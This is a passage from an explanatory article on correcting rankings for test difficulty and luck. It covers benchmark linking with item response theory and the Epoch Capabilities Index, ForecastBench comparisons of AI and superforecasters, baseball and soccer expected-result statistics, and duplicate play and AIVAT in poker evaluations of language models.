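and B's lead over C is

log(55/45) − log(40/60) = 0.20 − (−0.41) = 0.61.

B's lead over A shrinks to 0.07 in log-odds, or less than 2 percentage points near the middle of a test. It shrinks because moving from 70% to 80% removes a third of the errors, which raises the log-odds more than a 10-point gain in the middle of the range does.

The comparison also depends on the tests' slopes. If the hard test had twice the slope of the easy one, B's lead over C would shrink to 0.30 on the ability scale, and A would be ahead by 0.24. One linking model is not enough to estimate the slopes, which requires several models of different ability with scores on both tests.

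Any error in C's scores also directly affects the comparison between A and B. If C had scored 45% on the hard test, A and B would be tied in points, and A would lead by 0.14 in log-odds. If each test has 100 questions and two models' results on the same test have the usual correlation of 0.5, B's 5-point lead has a standard error of about 6.6 points.

More linking models help up to a point. If every score has independent luck with variance v, and m models link the two tests, the estimated difference between A and B has variance 2v(1 + 1/m), which is 4v with one link and 2.2v with ten. But if the linking models are all weak in the hard test's subject, for instance because they come from one developer that neglected it, the test will look too hard and B will look too good. Adding more models with the same weakness won't correct this.

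### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI applies this method to AI benchmarks in general. Its index rates 264 models from their scores on 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of model m on benchmark b:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The steeper the slope, the less capability a model must gain to raise its score by a given amount. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 more on WeirdML.

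The first version of the index, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used least squares. The current version is Bayesian. It starts from flat priors on capability and difficulty, so it doesn't assume that newer or larger models are better, and it estimates all the parameters together. Observed scores scatter around the expected score μ with a standard deviation of 2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ)). This has the same shape as the coin-flip formula, but σ_b is a noise level estimated separately for each benchmark.

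Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its normalized scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. A model that has scored 99% on everything is like an undefeated team, since its results put no upper limit on its ability. Once a model qualifies, the fit uses all its scores, including the extreme ones.

The published rating is the average of the plausible values, with a 90% credible interval around it. Given the data and the assumptions, the model's capability has a 90% probability of lying in that interval. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so those two ratings have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval reflects uncertainty about its position relative to them.

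In one set of results from Epoch AI, OpenAI's o3 had a rating of 147.1 (interval 145.3 to 148.5) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had 144.6 (interval 142.6 to 147.3). The intervals overlap, so the order is uncertain. The best rating rose by about 14 points a year in that period, so the gap between the two models equals about two months of progress.

The intervals are probably too narrow for some models, because the fit treats the noise in the formula as independent across benchmarks. That noise has to cover luck, differences in scaffolds and any special strengths of a model. If a model does well on four coding benchmarks because its developer concentrated on coding, the fit counts the four scores as separate pieces of evidence for general capability.

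Difficulty is hardest to estimate for new benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks were probably too high, because few models had yet done well on them. When every score is near zero, it is hard to tell a difficult benchmark from an extremely difficult one.

### How plain averages fail

Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated incomplete score tables to see when an adjustment is worthwhile. Without one, systems of different ability can get the same score. If the slopes are 1, a strong system of ability 2.0 that takes only hard tests (difficulty 1.0) and a weak one of ability −0.5 that takes only easy tests (difficulty −1.5) should both score 73%.

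Kang invented four sets of competitors with known abilities and compared the true ranking with the rankings from plain averaging and item response theory. A rank correlation of 1 means the order was exactly right.

| Simulated setting | Cells filled | Range of difficulty | Correlation, plain average | Correlation, item response theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language benchmarks | 100% | 1.61 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
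| Drug trials | 65% | 2.50 | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Self-driving cars | 60% | 2.50 | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Security products | 67% | 3.50 | 0.809 | 1.000 |

In the last setting, the second-best product fell to fifth by plain averaging because it had mostly faced sophisticated attacks.

Kang then varied the gaps in the score table and the range of test difficulty over 150 combinations. When the gaps followed difficulty, so that some systems mostly took easy tests and others mostly took hard ones, the correlation for plain averaging fell as low as 0.24. Random gaps did much less damage, and the correlation never fell below 0.77. With a complete table, plain averaging did well whatever the difficulties were.

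Kang got near-perfect results for item response theory when fitting the two-parameter model to data generated from that same model, so the method's assumptions were true by construction. Each filled cell also held at least 100 trials, so luck had little effect on the scores. Kang acknowledges that the design favors the method and that real benchmarks may not follow the model. The simulations are therefore weak evidence about how well the correction works on real scores, though they are good evidence that averages fail.

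### When developers choose the schedule

A sports league decides who plays whom and publishes every result, so a team cannot leave its losses out of the standings. But AI developers often decide which benchmarks to run and which scores to report, so a score may be missing from the table because it was disappointing.

None of the methods above correct for this. They adjust for the difficulty of the tests a model took, and they assume that the reported scores are a fair sample of how it did on tests of that difficulty. Suppose a developer runs 12 benchmarks and publishes the six on which its model did best relative to its general level. If scores deviate from that level with a standard deviation of 5 points, the published six will be about 3.7 points too high on average. Publishing the best 50 out of 100 would produce a slightly larger bias and a much narrower interval, so the error would look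 like precision. (Publishing the best of several private variants also inflates scores by selection, but there the developer selects among models and here among tests.)

Selective reporting can also hurt developers who report everything. If most of the scores on a benchmark come from developers who publish only good results, the benchmark will look easier than it is, and a model with an ordinary score will be rated too low. Much of the bias cancels in comparisons between developers who are equally selective.

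Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick their scores and that relying on those scores alone could bias the index. Epoch AI therefore runs some benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, both of which report scores however they turn out. This reduces the bias, but some remains because the data still include developers' own scores. An evaluator could estimate the remaining bias by comparing, for the same models, how far developers' scores and independent scores lie above the fitted curves. The difference would also include the effect of scaffolds, since developers may use better ones.

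Some scores are missing for more innocent reasons. Epoch AI prioritizes the most capable models, so its coverage of smaller ones is patchier. Evaluators also have little reason to run a benchmark on which every new model would score 99%. These gaps depend on a model's general capability, which the fit can take into account.

ForecastBench, a test of predicting future events, has a rule similar to a league's forfeit rule. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, reports that an entrant must answer 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and that scorers count a missing answer as a forecast of 50%. Entrants therefore gain little by skipping hard questions. The benchmark tables that companies publish with new models have no such rule.

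Developers can also train a model specifically to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of downloadable models do this more aggressively. If so, the index would understate the gap between these models and closed ones.

### One scale or several

Giving each model a single rating assumes that a better model is better on every benchmark, apart from noise. The index fits well enough for this to be a reasonable approximation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the index explained an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. Epoch AI found that correlations between single benchmarks and the index ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90.

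That correlation exists partly because each benchmark contributes to the index. The wide range of models also raises it, because models released years apart differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI points out.

The errors also have a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models tended to score higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

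Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for such patterns. Every benchmark had a positive weight on the first component, which accounted for about half of the variance. The second component had positive weights for tasks such as operating a computer, and negative weights for video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-ranked models on the second component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

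The second component was only about as large as the largest one random data would produce, so the statistical evidence for it is borderline. The analysis also had to fill in missing scores using the results of the five most similar models, which may have made the table look more orderly than it is. The pattern is more credible because it agrees with the index's errors on individual benchmarks and with Anthropic's known emphasis on coding agents.

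Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one component dominates. A single underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may be improving many separate abilities at the same time because customers want all of them. Both would produce the same table today. But if the second explanation is correct and a developer specializes, a high rating would not predict performance on the tasks that developer ignored.

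People are harder to fit on the scale. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models do well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI. A single ability score can't rank people above these models on one test and below them on the other.

An extension of the index from summer 2026 therefore gives each test taker four abilities, which its developers interpret as fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. It predicted left-out scores much better than one scale did, which is good evidence that one scale is too few. But only 6% of its table had scores, and at first, repeated fits of the same data produced different sets of abilities. To get consistent axes, the developers had to assume that human experts are at least as good as other people on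 every axis and that new versions in a model family tend to improve. Four of the ten runs still placed the human groups differently, so the scores barely determine what the other scales should be.

Hofmann and colleagues found something similar with individual questions. Fitting all six benchmarks together, with either one ability or several, worked worse than fitting each benchmark separately.

A simpler compromise is to keep the benchmark difficulties fixed and re-estimate only the models' ratings. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* does this separately for mathematics and software, using only scores from each field. A model with a general rating of 155 and a mathematics rating of 160 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general rating of 160. For a buyer who needs a model for one field, that field's rating is the better starting point, though it depends on fewer scores.

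### Results that go in circles

Bradley-Terry also assumes that all competitors can be placed on a single scale of strength. Under the model, if P usually beats Q and Q usually beats R, then P must beat R at least as often as P beats Q and at least as often as Q beats R. This is false in rock-paper-scissors, so no set of strengths can describe that game. Twenty competitors form 190 pairs, each with its own win probability, and Bradley-Terry describes them all with 19 numbers.

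Benchmark tables can produce circular rankings too. If three models rank A-B-C from best to worst on the first benchmark, B-C-A on the second and C-A-B on the third, then A beats B on two of the three benchmarks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two.

Luck alone can produce a circle of results, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If three equal teams each play the other two once, this happens a quarter of the time. An analyst needs repeated games between the same competitors to tell whether a circle reflects skill or luck.

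Fang and colleagues describe methods for cases where competitors really do beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. These methods estimate the whole table of pairwise probabilities under looser assumptions, but they need more data and don't produce a ranking by themselves. Ranking competitors by their average success against all the others always gives an order, but that order depends on who else takes part. Adding more players of rock, for example, raises paper's average. This method also ignores indirect comparisons, so it works poorly when the table has many gaps. For a buyer choosing between two models, a direct comparison on relevant tasks is more useful than an overall ranking.

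### Weak links

Even when chains of comparisons connect all the competitors in a table, the connections may be weak. In the simple rating system, treating each game as a one-ohm resistor between the two teams gives an exact measure of this weakness. The luck variance of the difference between any two ratings is the variance of one game times the electrical resistance between those teams. Resistance adds up along a chain of games and falls when separate routes connect the teams.

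P and Q were three games apart, which gave the standard deviation of 21 points. If they also played each other once, the two routes, with resistances of 3 and 1, would have a combined resistance of 0.75, and the standard deviation would fall to about 10 points. A single game between distantly connected teams can therefore add more information than many games between teams that are already well connected.

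AI evaluators can often fill in a missing result by running an old benchmark on a new model, or a new benchmark on an old model that is still available. No sports league can schedule a match between the champions of 1975 and 2025. Game Arena chooses how many games to add systematically. For every pair of models, its scheduler estimates the probability that their fitted order is correct, and it cuts the number of planned games only when that probability passes 95%. A new model starts with a full set of games against every existing one. Plomecka and colleagues report that this scheduler avoided 61.7% of the games that a fixed schedule would have required.

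### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The comparison between AI and human forecasters on ForecastBench shows how much can depend on a weak link. The benchmark asks for the probability of events such as a rise in an inflation measure by a certain date. It uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

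The human forecasters are superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Thirty-nine of them answered one set of questions in July 2024, and AI systems have answered new questions since then. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger note in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters.

The benchmark bridges the gap by subtracting each question's difficulty from the Brier score. Half of the questions come from databases, and for these it fits

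score = forecaster effect + question effect + error.

This is the simple rating system with questions as opponents, and models that took part in several rounds link those rounds together. The other half of the questions come from prediction markets, sites where people bet on events or give their own forecasts. For these questions, difficulty is the squared error of the market's own probability on the day forecasts are due. The market is the common opponent, like model C.

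Dominus calculates that the superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173 in Brier score (0.0830 to 0.1003) on the 57 market questions from 2024 with known outcomes. The best AI system, from the company Cassi AI, beat the market by 0.0220 on later questions.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value for the difference was 0.41 for Cassi AI's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results don't show that the systems and the superforecasters are equally good, because a test with only 57 human market questions could easily have missed a moderate difference. The institute, which runs ForecastBench, also warned that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable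 with time.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses and so has a commercial interest in the answer, raised several objections. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that developers now know what types of database questions to expect, while the superforecasters saw them for the first time. It also says that the superforecasters had little time to answer many questions and did not work in teams, although research has found that they do better in teams. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that people who last took part in 2024 have had no chance to improve, unlike the AI systems.

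Adjusting for difficulty cannot answer these objections, because they concern the conditions of the 2024 test. The result applies to superforecasters working mostly alone under time pressure. It seems likely that teams would do better on these questions, but this is not known.

Dominus tested whether the adjustment is fair, which requires a forecaster's lead over the market to be the same on easy and hard questions. Across 423,396 forecasts, the lead tended to be larger on harder questions. When the market's error rose by one unit, the average forecaster's error rose by only about two thirds of a unit, so forecasters with harder questions looked better than they should. This had almost no effect on the human comparison, because the mix of questions in 2024 was not unusual in the relevant way. Correcting for it would change the superforecasters' lead from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

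The published scale is more confusing than the adjustment. ForecastBench converts adjusted scores to an index from 0 to 100 that depends on the average difficulty of all market questions so far. As that average rose in 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 in four months, although neither their forecasts nor their lead over the market had changed. Readers can therefore compare index values only if they are from the same day.

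Another problem is that entrants may see the market price before they answer and copy it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions, and the superforecasters had also seen prices. The adjustment limits how much entrants can gain by copying, since one that submitted the market's price from the due date would score zero on every question, hard or easy. Of the 527 forecasters that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

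Using the market as the link also assumes that the market is as hard to beat now as it was in 2024. If markets have become more accurate, perhaps because traders now use AI, the same lead takes more skill today, and the adjustment underrates the newer systems. It overrates them if markets have become less accurate. The institute announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. If people and AI systems answered the same questions, a paired comparison could replace the link through the market.

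## Evidence from games whose luck can be measured

Variance subtraction and shrinkage estimate how much luck a league's records contain, but they cannot show whether a particular team was lucky. In some games, an analyst can identify the events that depended on chance and replace each event's outcome with the average outcome for that event.

### Expected results in baseball and soccer

Baseball fans often judge a pitcher by his earned run average (ERA), the runs he allows per nine innings, excluding those caused by fielding errors. But when a batter hits the ball into the field of play, the result depends partly on the fielders and on where the ball happens to land. In 2001 Voros McCracken argued in Baseball Prospectus' *Pitching and Defense* that major league pitchers differ little, if at all, in their ability to prevent hits on balls in play. He kept each pitcher's own walks, strikeouts,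 home runs and hit batters, and gave every pitcher the league-average rate of hits on balls in play.

In 2000, for example, Dave Burba allowed 180 hits on about 558 balls in play, compared with 167 at the average rate. By the coin-flip formula, the number of hits on 558 balls has a standard deviation of about 11, so luck could easily explain the extra 13. McCracken's method adjusts Burba's ERA from 4.48 to 4.13.

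Fielding-independent pitching (FIP) is a simpler statistic based on the same idea:

FIP = (13 × home runs + 3 × (walks + hit batters) − 2 × strikeouts)/innings + constant

The constant in the FIP formula, usually about 3.1, puts FIP on the same scale as ERA. Baseball Reference's *Fielding Independent Pitching (FIP)* gives an average FIP of around 4.00. Burba's FIP was about 3.9.

McCracken's strongest evidence came from pitchers who were alike in everything except hits allowed. A year later, the high-hit group allowed hits on 29.2% of balls in play and the low-hit group on 29.1%, and their ERAs were identical. *A Point-Mass Mixture Random Effects Model for Pitching Metrics* (Piette, Braunstein and colleagues, 2010) cites a later study in which fielding-independent statistics predicted the next season's ERA better than ERA itself did. Fielding Independent Pitching (FIP) is also more consistent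 between seasons than ERA. Its year-to-year correlation is 0.65 in FanGraphs' *Year-to-Year Predictability of Pitcher Ball-in-Play Data*, while ERA's is 0.38 in SABR's *What Hitting Metrics Correlate Year-to-Year?* This is weaker evidence, because a statistic can be consistent without predicting runs.

The method also discards some skill. Tippett (2003), in *Can pitchers prevent hits on balls in play?*, found that pitchers with long careers allowed somewhat fewer hits on balls in play. McCracken accepted that pitchers with unusual deliveries, such as Tim Wakefield, might be exceptions. Piette and colleagues compared 20 statistics over 35 seasons and estimated that 80% of starting pitchers had a lasting rate of hits on balls in play that differed from the league average. The share was 97% for FIP and 94% for ERA. Among relief pitchers, the share was higher for ERA (87%) than for FIP (73%).

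FIP in effect replaces a pitcher's rate of hits on balls in play with the average. FanGraphs' *Projecting BABIP Using Batted Ball Data* reports a correlation of 0.24 between seasons for that rate, which suggests keeping about a quarter of a pitcher's difference from the average, or 3 of Burba's 13 extra hits. His teammates and ballpark may partly explain even those 3.

Expected goals do the same for soccer. Each shot counts as the probability that a typical player would score from that position, and a team's total is the sum. A team that takes ten shots with a 10% chance each has 1.0 expected goals, although it will score three or more 7% of the time. Analysts generally find that expected goals forecast a team's later results better than its actual goals do, at least early in a season. A match averages about 25 shots but fewer than three goals, so shots contain more information. The statistic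 leaves out finishing, the skill of scoring from a given position. Lionel Messi scored more than his expected goals season after season, which is hard to attribute to luck.

### Playing the same cards twice

Analysts know the probability of every card in poker, whereas in baseball and soccer they have to estimate the probabilities. Most AI research on poker uses a two-player game called heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and the dealer reveals five shared cards in stages, with betting at each stage. One player starts each hand with a forced bet called the big blind, and researchers usually report results in big blinds per 100 hands.

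Luck has a large effect on poker results. In simulations in *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016), the result of a hand had a standard deviation of 13 big blinds, so the standard error after n hands is 1,300/√n big blinds per 100 hands. A strong professional wins about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026). That edge would take about 270,000 hands to reach two standard errors. In 2015 a program called Claudico lost to four professionals by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands over 80,000 hands. This is a huge margin in poker, but the result was still on the edge of statistical significance.

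Duplicate play reduces this luck by having the players play the same cards twice, with their seats and cards swapped. Suppose a model wins 40 big blinds the first time and loses 30 the second. If the cards were worth the same to whoever held them, then

edge = (40 − 30)/2 = 5 per hand,

luck of the cards = (40 + 30)/2 = 35.

Duplicate play, like a paired comparison on the same questions, removes what both sides had in common. If the model's two results have a correlation of ρ, which should be negative, duplicate play needs only 1 + ρ times as many hands as ordinary play for the same precision. A correlation of −0.5 would halve the number. Some luck remains because the two versions of a hand soon diverge. One player may fold where the other stayed in, and each may choose at random whether to bluff.

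Human players would remember the cards, so organizers need two pairs of players, but for AI models one pair is enough.

### Poker and chess on Game Arena

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used duplicate play to compare ten models on Kaggle's platform of the same name. Each of the 45 pairs played 10,000 deals twice, for 900,000 hands, or about 180,000 per model. The models played in episodes of 100 hands and could adapt within an episode because they saw all its earlier hands, including their opponent's private cards. Hands within an episode therefore depend on each other, so the paper calculated confidence intervals with a block bootstrap, which resamples whole episodes instead of single hands.

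The chess ratings in the table are Bradley-Terry ratings from 40 games per pair, with the weakest model set to 0.

| Model | Poker, big blinds per 100 hands (95% interval) | Chess rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | +47 (40 to 54) | 933 |
| o3 | +30 (22 to 38) | 1009 |
| Grok 4 | +27 (15 to 39) | 773 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +18 (12 to 24) | 236 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +13 (6 to 20) | 189 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +6 (0 to 12) | 1297 |
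| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10 (−18 to −2) | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15 (−19 to −11) | 1325 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19 (−27 to −10) | 632 |
| GPT-5 mini | −95 (−103 to −87) | 525 |

GPT-5.2 is clearly first in poker and GPT-5 mini clearly last, but the order of o3 and Grok 4 is uncertain, as is the order of the two Claude models. At the standard deviation Burch and colleagues measured, 180,000 hands without duplicate play would give an interval of about ±6, and the reported intervals are generally no narrower. Models that bet heavily have larger swings, so duplicate play may still have helped, but it left a lot of luck in the results.

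The models ranked very differently in the two games, with a rank correlation of 0.16. Gemini 3 Pro was first in chess and eighth in poker, and its poker interval is too narrow for luck to explain the difference. It played poker too cautiously, voluntarily putting money in on 55% of its hands, compared with 96% for GPT-5.2. But boldness alone was not enough, since GPT-5 mini raised on 98% of the hands in which it acted first and lost more than any other model.

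Results also depend on the opponents, even after luck is removed. GPT-5 mini lost so heavily that playing it added an average of 10.5 big blinds per 100 hands to each rival's overall result. Grok 4 won most of its matches against only three of its nine opponents, but it came third because it beat weak players by large margins. It might have ranked lower in a stronger field.

### The luck of the role

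Game Arena's third game, Werewolf, adds luck through the assignment of roles. Two of the eight players are werewolves, who know each other's role, and the other six are villagers. Each night the werewolves eliminate someone. One villager, the seer, can learn a player's role, and another, the doctor, can protect a player. During the day the players debate and vote on whom to exile.

A model that is often on the stronger side will win more games. To measure the imbalance between sides, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had one model play all eight seats for 500 games under each of four sets of rules. The village won 73.4% of games under the standard rules and 56.7% under the final rules, which, among other changes, stop the doctor from protecting the same player two nights in a row.

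Their rating method starts with v(m, r), the share of games that model m won in role r, and compares models only within the same role:

advantage of A over B in role r = v(A, r) − v(B, r)

This removes the luck of the role, but the rating still needs a weight for each role. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues get the weights from an artificial game with three players. Two players each choose a model and try to maximize its advantage over the other player's model. The third chooses a role and tries to make the gap between the models as large as possible, so roles in which all models do equally well count for little. The solution is a correlated equilibrium, a distribution over combinations of choices in which no player can gain by deviating from its assigned choice. Of these equilibria, they use the one with maximum entropy, which spreads the weight as widely as possible. A model's rating is its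 average advantage over the opponents and roles drawn from this distribution. To keep noise from determining the weights, they first convert each gap in win rates into the probability that one model is really better.

Over 31,472 games with eight models, Gemini 3 Pro came first and GPT-5 mini last. Elo ratings produced the same order. If the village wins 56.7% of games, role luck accounts for only about 1% of the variance in whether a player wins, compared with 17% under the standard rules. The breakdown by role may be more useful. It shows, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was weak as the seer. Teammates also affect each result, as in basketball, but random assignment over thousands of games should average out most of their effect without a regression like adjusted plus-minus.

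### Correcting for every card

AIVAT, the action-informed value assessment tool, goes further than duplicate play by adjusting for each card as it appears. Suppose two players have each bet 50 big blinds with one card to come, and model A has an 80% chance of winning. Its expected result is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 50 = 30. If the last card is bad, A loses 50, so the card has lowered its expected result by 80. Subtracting that change gives −50 + 80 = 30. If the card is good, the same calculation gives 50 − 20 = 30, so the luck of the last card doesn't affect the corrected result.

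Earlier in a hand, nobody knows the exact expected results, so AIVAT uses estimates. In the formula of Burch and colleagues, the corrected result of a finished hand z is

AIVAT(z) = [Σ π(z′)v(z′)]/[Σ π(z′)] + Σ k_H(z),

and each correction is

k_H(z) = [Σₐ Σₕ π(h·a)uₕ(a)]/[Σₕ π(h)] − [Σₕ π(h·o)uₕ(o)]/[Σₕ π(h·o)].

Here v is the amount won. The method requires knowing the strategy of at least one player. The first fraction averages over the private cards that this player could have held, because the opponent could not see them and would have acted the same way. H is the set of situations h that the player could have been in at one point in the hand, a is anything that could have happened next, and o is what did happen. uₕ(a) is the estimated value after a, and π is the probability that the cards and the known strategy lead to a given point in the hand. The corrections cover this player's random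 choices as well as the cards, so a lucky bluff does not count as skill.

With only one possible situation, the correction is the average of u over everything that could have happened, minus u for what did happen. Its own average is

Σ p(a)u(a) − Σ p(a)u(a) = 0,

whatever the values of u. The estimate is therefore unbiased even when u is poor, provided that the probabilities p are right and u was fixed in advance.

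Poor estimates make the corrected result less precise, but they don't favor either player. In the example, suppose the estimates wrongly give A +20 after a good card and −40 after a bad one. Their average is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 40 = 8. The corrected result is 50 + 8 − 20 = 38 after a good card and −50 + 8 + 40 = −2 after a bad one, which still averages 0.8 × 38 − 0.2 × 2 = 30. The standard deviation falls from 40 to 16, rather than to zero as it would with accurate estimates. If the estimates were reversed, at −50 for the good card and +50 for the bad one, the average corrected result would still be 30, but the standard deviation would double from 40 to 80.

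### The GTO Wizard Benchmark

Provost and colleagues, who work for the poker training company GTO Wizard, used AIVAT to test language models against the company's poker program. The program approximates a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Each model played 5,000 hands without tools. The researchers describe the margins below as the standard deviation of the match, so a 95% interval would be about twice as wide. The last column, calculated from these margins, shows each model's lead over the next.

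| Model | Luck-adjusted result, big blinds per 100 hands | Lead over the next model, in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 ± 3.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 ± 3.7 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −18.2 ± 3.9 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 ± 10.1 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 ± 7.5 | 0.1 |
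| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 4.5 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −39.2 ± 9.6 | 0.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 ± 12.5 | 0.9 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 ± 15.1 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o | −64.9 ± 15.0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −107.9 ± 9.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −189.7 ± 15.3 | – |

Only one of the 13 neighboring pairs, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Mini, is more than two standard errors apart. Differences between models further apart in the ranking are clearer. For example, GPT-5.3 at its highest setting did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro by 2.7 standard errors. Every model lost to the program, and GPT-4o and Grok 4 lost about as much as a player that folds every hand, which loses 64.6 per 100 hands.

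Grok 4 had finished third on Game Arena, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but here it did worst of the three. The margins of error are wide and the rules differed, but the type of opponent probably matters too. Aggressive play can win a lot from weak models and lose to a program that seldom makes mistakes. The benchmark also misses some weaknesses, because GTO Wizard's program does not adapt to exploit predictable play. Similarly, someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, although anyone who noticed the habit could exploit it.

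GTO Wizard supplies both the opponent and the tool that measures luck, and it has a commercial interest in its program staying unbeaten. The program is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check the value estimates. They can compare the adjusted results with the chips won, which the benchmark also reports. But luck affects chip winnings so much over 5,000 hands that this comparison would reveal only a large error.

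Newer models have since replaced those in both tables. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, May 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 scored −13.2 ± 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored −17.0 ± 2.8 against the same program. A scaffold that selected relevant advice from poker experts and limited the model to reasonable actions improved GPT-5.5's result to −5.7 ± 2.1. AIVAT removes luck but not the effect of circumstances such as this help, so some of that gain comes from the experts' skill. As of June 2026, GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* stated that no language model had won.

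### How many hands AIVAT saves

Reports of how much AIVAT saves range from almost nothing to a factor of 74, mainly because they measure different things. Using value estimates from a small, crude version of the game, Burch and colleagues reduced the standard deviation per hand by 68%, from 26.0 chips to 8.1. The number of hands needed is proportional to the variance, so it falls by a factor of (26.0/8.1)², or about ten. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives the same 68% and notes that AIVAT did even better with DeepStack, a stronger poker program.

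The reduction in noise also depends on how well the estimates fit the players. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny poker game used in research, near-perfect estimates reduced the standard deviation by 99.8%. When the opponent called or raised at random, the reduction fell to 75%, because the estimates were based on sensible play.

Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, analyzed 71,439 hands played by 15 combinations of language models and scaffolds. AIVAT reduced the variance by a median factor of 54, probably because the value estimates were better than those from 2016. They then asked how soon an evaluator could stop playing. In their simulation, repeatedly checking an ordinary confidence interval and stopping at the first favorable result produced false positives 61% of the time. They therefore used confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often the evaluator checks them.

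With an approximate confidence sequence, matches without AIVAT needed a median of 74 times as many hands to reach the target precision as matches with it. This ratio is higher than 54 partly because the intervals include an allowance for repeated checking, which grows as the match gets longer. The target was plus or minus one big blind per hand, or 100 big blinds per 100 hands, which is too coarse to separate most of the models in GTO Wizard's table.

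With an exact confidence sequence, the median saving was only a factor of 1.37. This method needs an upper limit B on the size of any corrected result, and after n hands its 95% interval extends at least 4B × log(40)/n either side of the estimate. If B were 200 big blinds, reaching the target would take at least 2,950 hands, however little luck was left. The factor of 74 therefore applies to quick screening, and the factor of 1.37 applies when a strict guarantee is needed. Both are consistent with the original factor of ten, which is for matches of a fixed length.

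### Faults in the value estimates

AIVAT's guarantee fails if someone adjusts the value estimates after seeing the cards. Kim and Sandholm (2026) demonstrated this in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, using 10,000 published hands between Pluribus, a poker program, and human professionals. When they chose the estimates that made the corrected results vary as little as possible, all 14 players appeared to win about 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. They could also choose estimates that made every player appear to have won, or every player appear to have lost, with overwhelming statistical significance in both cases.

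They stress that the original analysis of Pluribus did not have this fault. It also shows how useful the method can be. Pluribus lost 7.0 big blinds per 100 hands in actual chips, with a standard error of 8.8, but won 4.8 after the AIVAT adjustment, with a standard error of 2.5. Analysts can avoid the fault by fixing the value estimates before the match. *AV-AIVAT*, by Li and colleagues, allows the estimates to improve during a match, but only by learning from earlier hands.

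Kim and Sandholm also tried giving less weight to hands whose value estimates were uncertain. This required 43% fewer hands than weighting all hands equally, but only about 27% fewer than using no correction, because the equally weighted estimate was noisier than the uncorrected results. Weighting can also introduce bias if the uncertain hands tend to be better or worse than the others.

### Where the probabilities are unknown

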